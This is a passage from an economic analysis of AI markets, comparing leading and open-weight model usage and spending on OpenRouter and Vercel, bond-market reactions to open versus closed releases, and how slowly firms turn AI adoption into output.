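None of these figures is a share of the whole market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data leave out everything people buy directly from developers or cloud companies, as well as apps such as ChatGPT. Most people who use Claude don't reach it through OpenRouter. The data also miss open models that companies run on their own machines, so they undercount both closed and open models.

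Token counts are also a poor measure of work. A coding agent may send the same long text to a model repeatedly, and its tokens are counted each time. Developers charge much less for text a model has already processed, which is one reason DeepSeek's most popular model costs OpenRouter customers less than one cent per million input tokens on average. That model handled 100 trillion tokens in a week, while Claude Opus 5.5 handled 6.55 trillion. At October's list prices for input, the DeepSeek model's tokens would cost $15 million and Claude's would cost $26 million.

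Followers won this traffic mostly from growth in the market rather than from American developers. OpenRouter handled 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025 and 210 trillion a year later. The three American models in its top nine now process more than twice as much as the whole platform did in November 2025. Google is an exception. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from almost 40% in April to 11% in July, and DeepSeek took most of the share Google lost in July.

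A follower earns more if it gets closer to the frontier. On Vercel, customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's models. These two models account for the whole increase in open-weight spending in July. DeepSeek overtook Google to become the second-largest developer by tokens, but its share of spending barely moved.

Competition limits what open-weight developers can charge, because other companies can run their models too. More than 40 suppliers offer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. These prices also put pressure on leading companies, which have released cheaper models of their own. On Vercel, 85% of OpenAI's growth in July came from GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell by 42% in a month.

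Interconnects predicts that businesses built around open models will together capture more value than the leading companies, but that this value will be split into many small shares. Open-weight models receive 8.6% of spending on Vercel, which is far short of that prediction. But spending is a poor measure of their value to users, because a lower price leaves more of the benefit with the buyer.

### How investors react to open models

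If open models spread the benefits of AI more widely, investors might react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tested this using yields on US government bonds (the returns investors get for lending to the government). He compared yields 15 trading days before and after 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

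Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise around open releases is less certain on its own. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

One explanation is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, so companies borrow more to invest and interest rates rise. Investors may also expect faster growth, which gives people less reason to save. Standard theory also predicts the same rise if investors think a catastrophe has become more likely. Björkegren doesn't claim to know which explanation is right, and he warns that release dates may coincide with other news.

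How far a model was behind the frontier made no consistent difference to bond yields. That fits the view that a lag of a few months matters less to the economy than who can use a model. But the test covered only 47 releases, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Share prices provide even less evidence. Across all the releases, Björkegren found no clear pattern in American technology companies' share prices, although Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1.

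### How slowly use turns into output

Most American firms don't use AI yet. The share using it rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), which draws on a Census Bureau survey. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, growth will speed up at first and the share could reach 50% in late 2029.

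Using AI also doesn't guarantee a financial return. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), McKinsey found that 37% of organisations reported any effect from AI on their earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The effect may have grown among the organisations that reported one.

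In programming, much of the gain from AI can be lost before software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the products. But somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and find users, and a model that writes code faster won't help much with that.

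### Comparing the two delays

If a company needs two years to reorganise its work around a new AI ability, and followers offer that ability after six months, the company will have a cheaper alternative for the last 18 months of the project and may never need the leader's model.

The same comparison works for countries. Suppose one country has the best models and its firms adopt AI at the recent American rate of six percentage points a year. A second country's firms adopt at the same rate, but its models are six months behind, which delays all adoption by six months. A third country has the best models, but its firms adopt half as fast.

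| Years after July 2026 | Best models, normal adoption | Models six months behind | Best models, half-speed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% of firms | 19% | 22% |
| 1 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| 5 | 52% | 49% | 37% |

After a year, slow adoption costs as much as the lag in models, and after five years it costs five times as much. This comparison probably still overstates the cost of the lag, since many firms that don't use AI today could already benefit from six-month-old models. The figures support the argument that adoption matters more than invention, at least for the average firm.

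The lag matters much sooner for a small group of heavy users than it does on average. On Vercel's service, 81% of the tokens in July went to models that hadn't been available there six months earlier. These customers have already built their software around AI, so they can use a better model within days. If they could use only followers' models, the quality they get would drop immediately. Better models may also lead more firms to start using AI, although the share that do rose only from 18% to 22% during eight months of rapid improvement.

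### Where a few months matter

Slow adoption makes a lead more valuable in cyber defence, because defenders need to finish their repairs before open-weight models catch up. If a hospital needs nine months to find and fix its systems' weaknesses, and the open-weight lag is six months, it is exposed for three months. Each extra month of lag would shorten that exposure by a month. AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag range from four to nearly seven months, which is short compared with the time many organisations take to replace old software.

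AI developers can adopt a new model in their research much faster than a bank or a factory can adopt one, because they are the first to use their own models and have less to reorganise. A few months without the leader's latest model could therefore slow a follower's research, and the delay would grow if AI starts to speed up research as much as some people expect.

A few months also matter when the first to finish takes most of the reward, as with a patent or a large contract. A drug company that finds a molecule one month before its rival can own the rights to it for 20 years. But better AI would have to be the reason the company finished first, and the drug would still need years of trials, which a better model can't shorten much.
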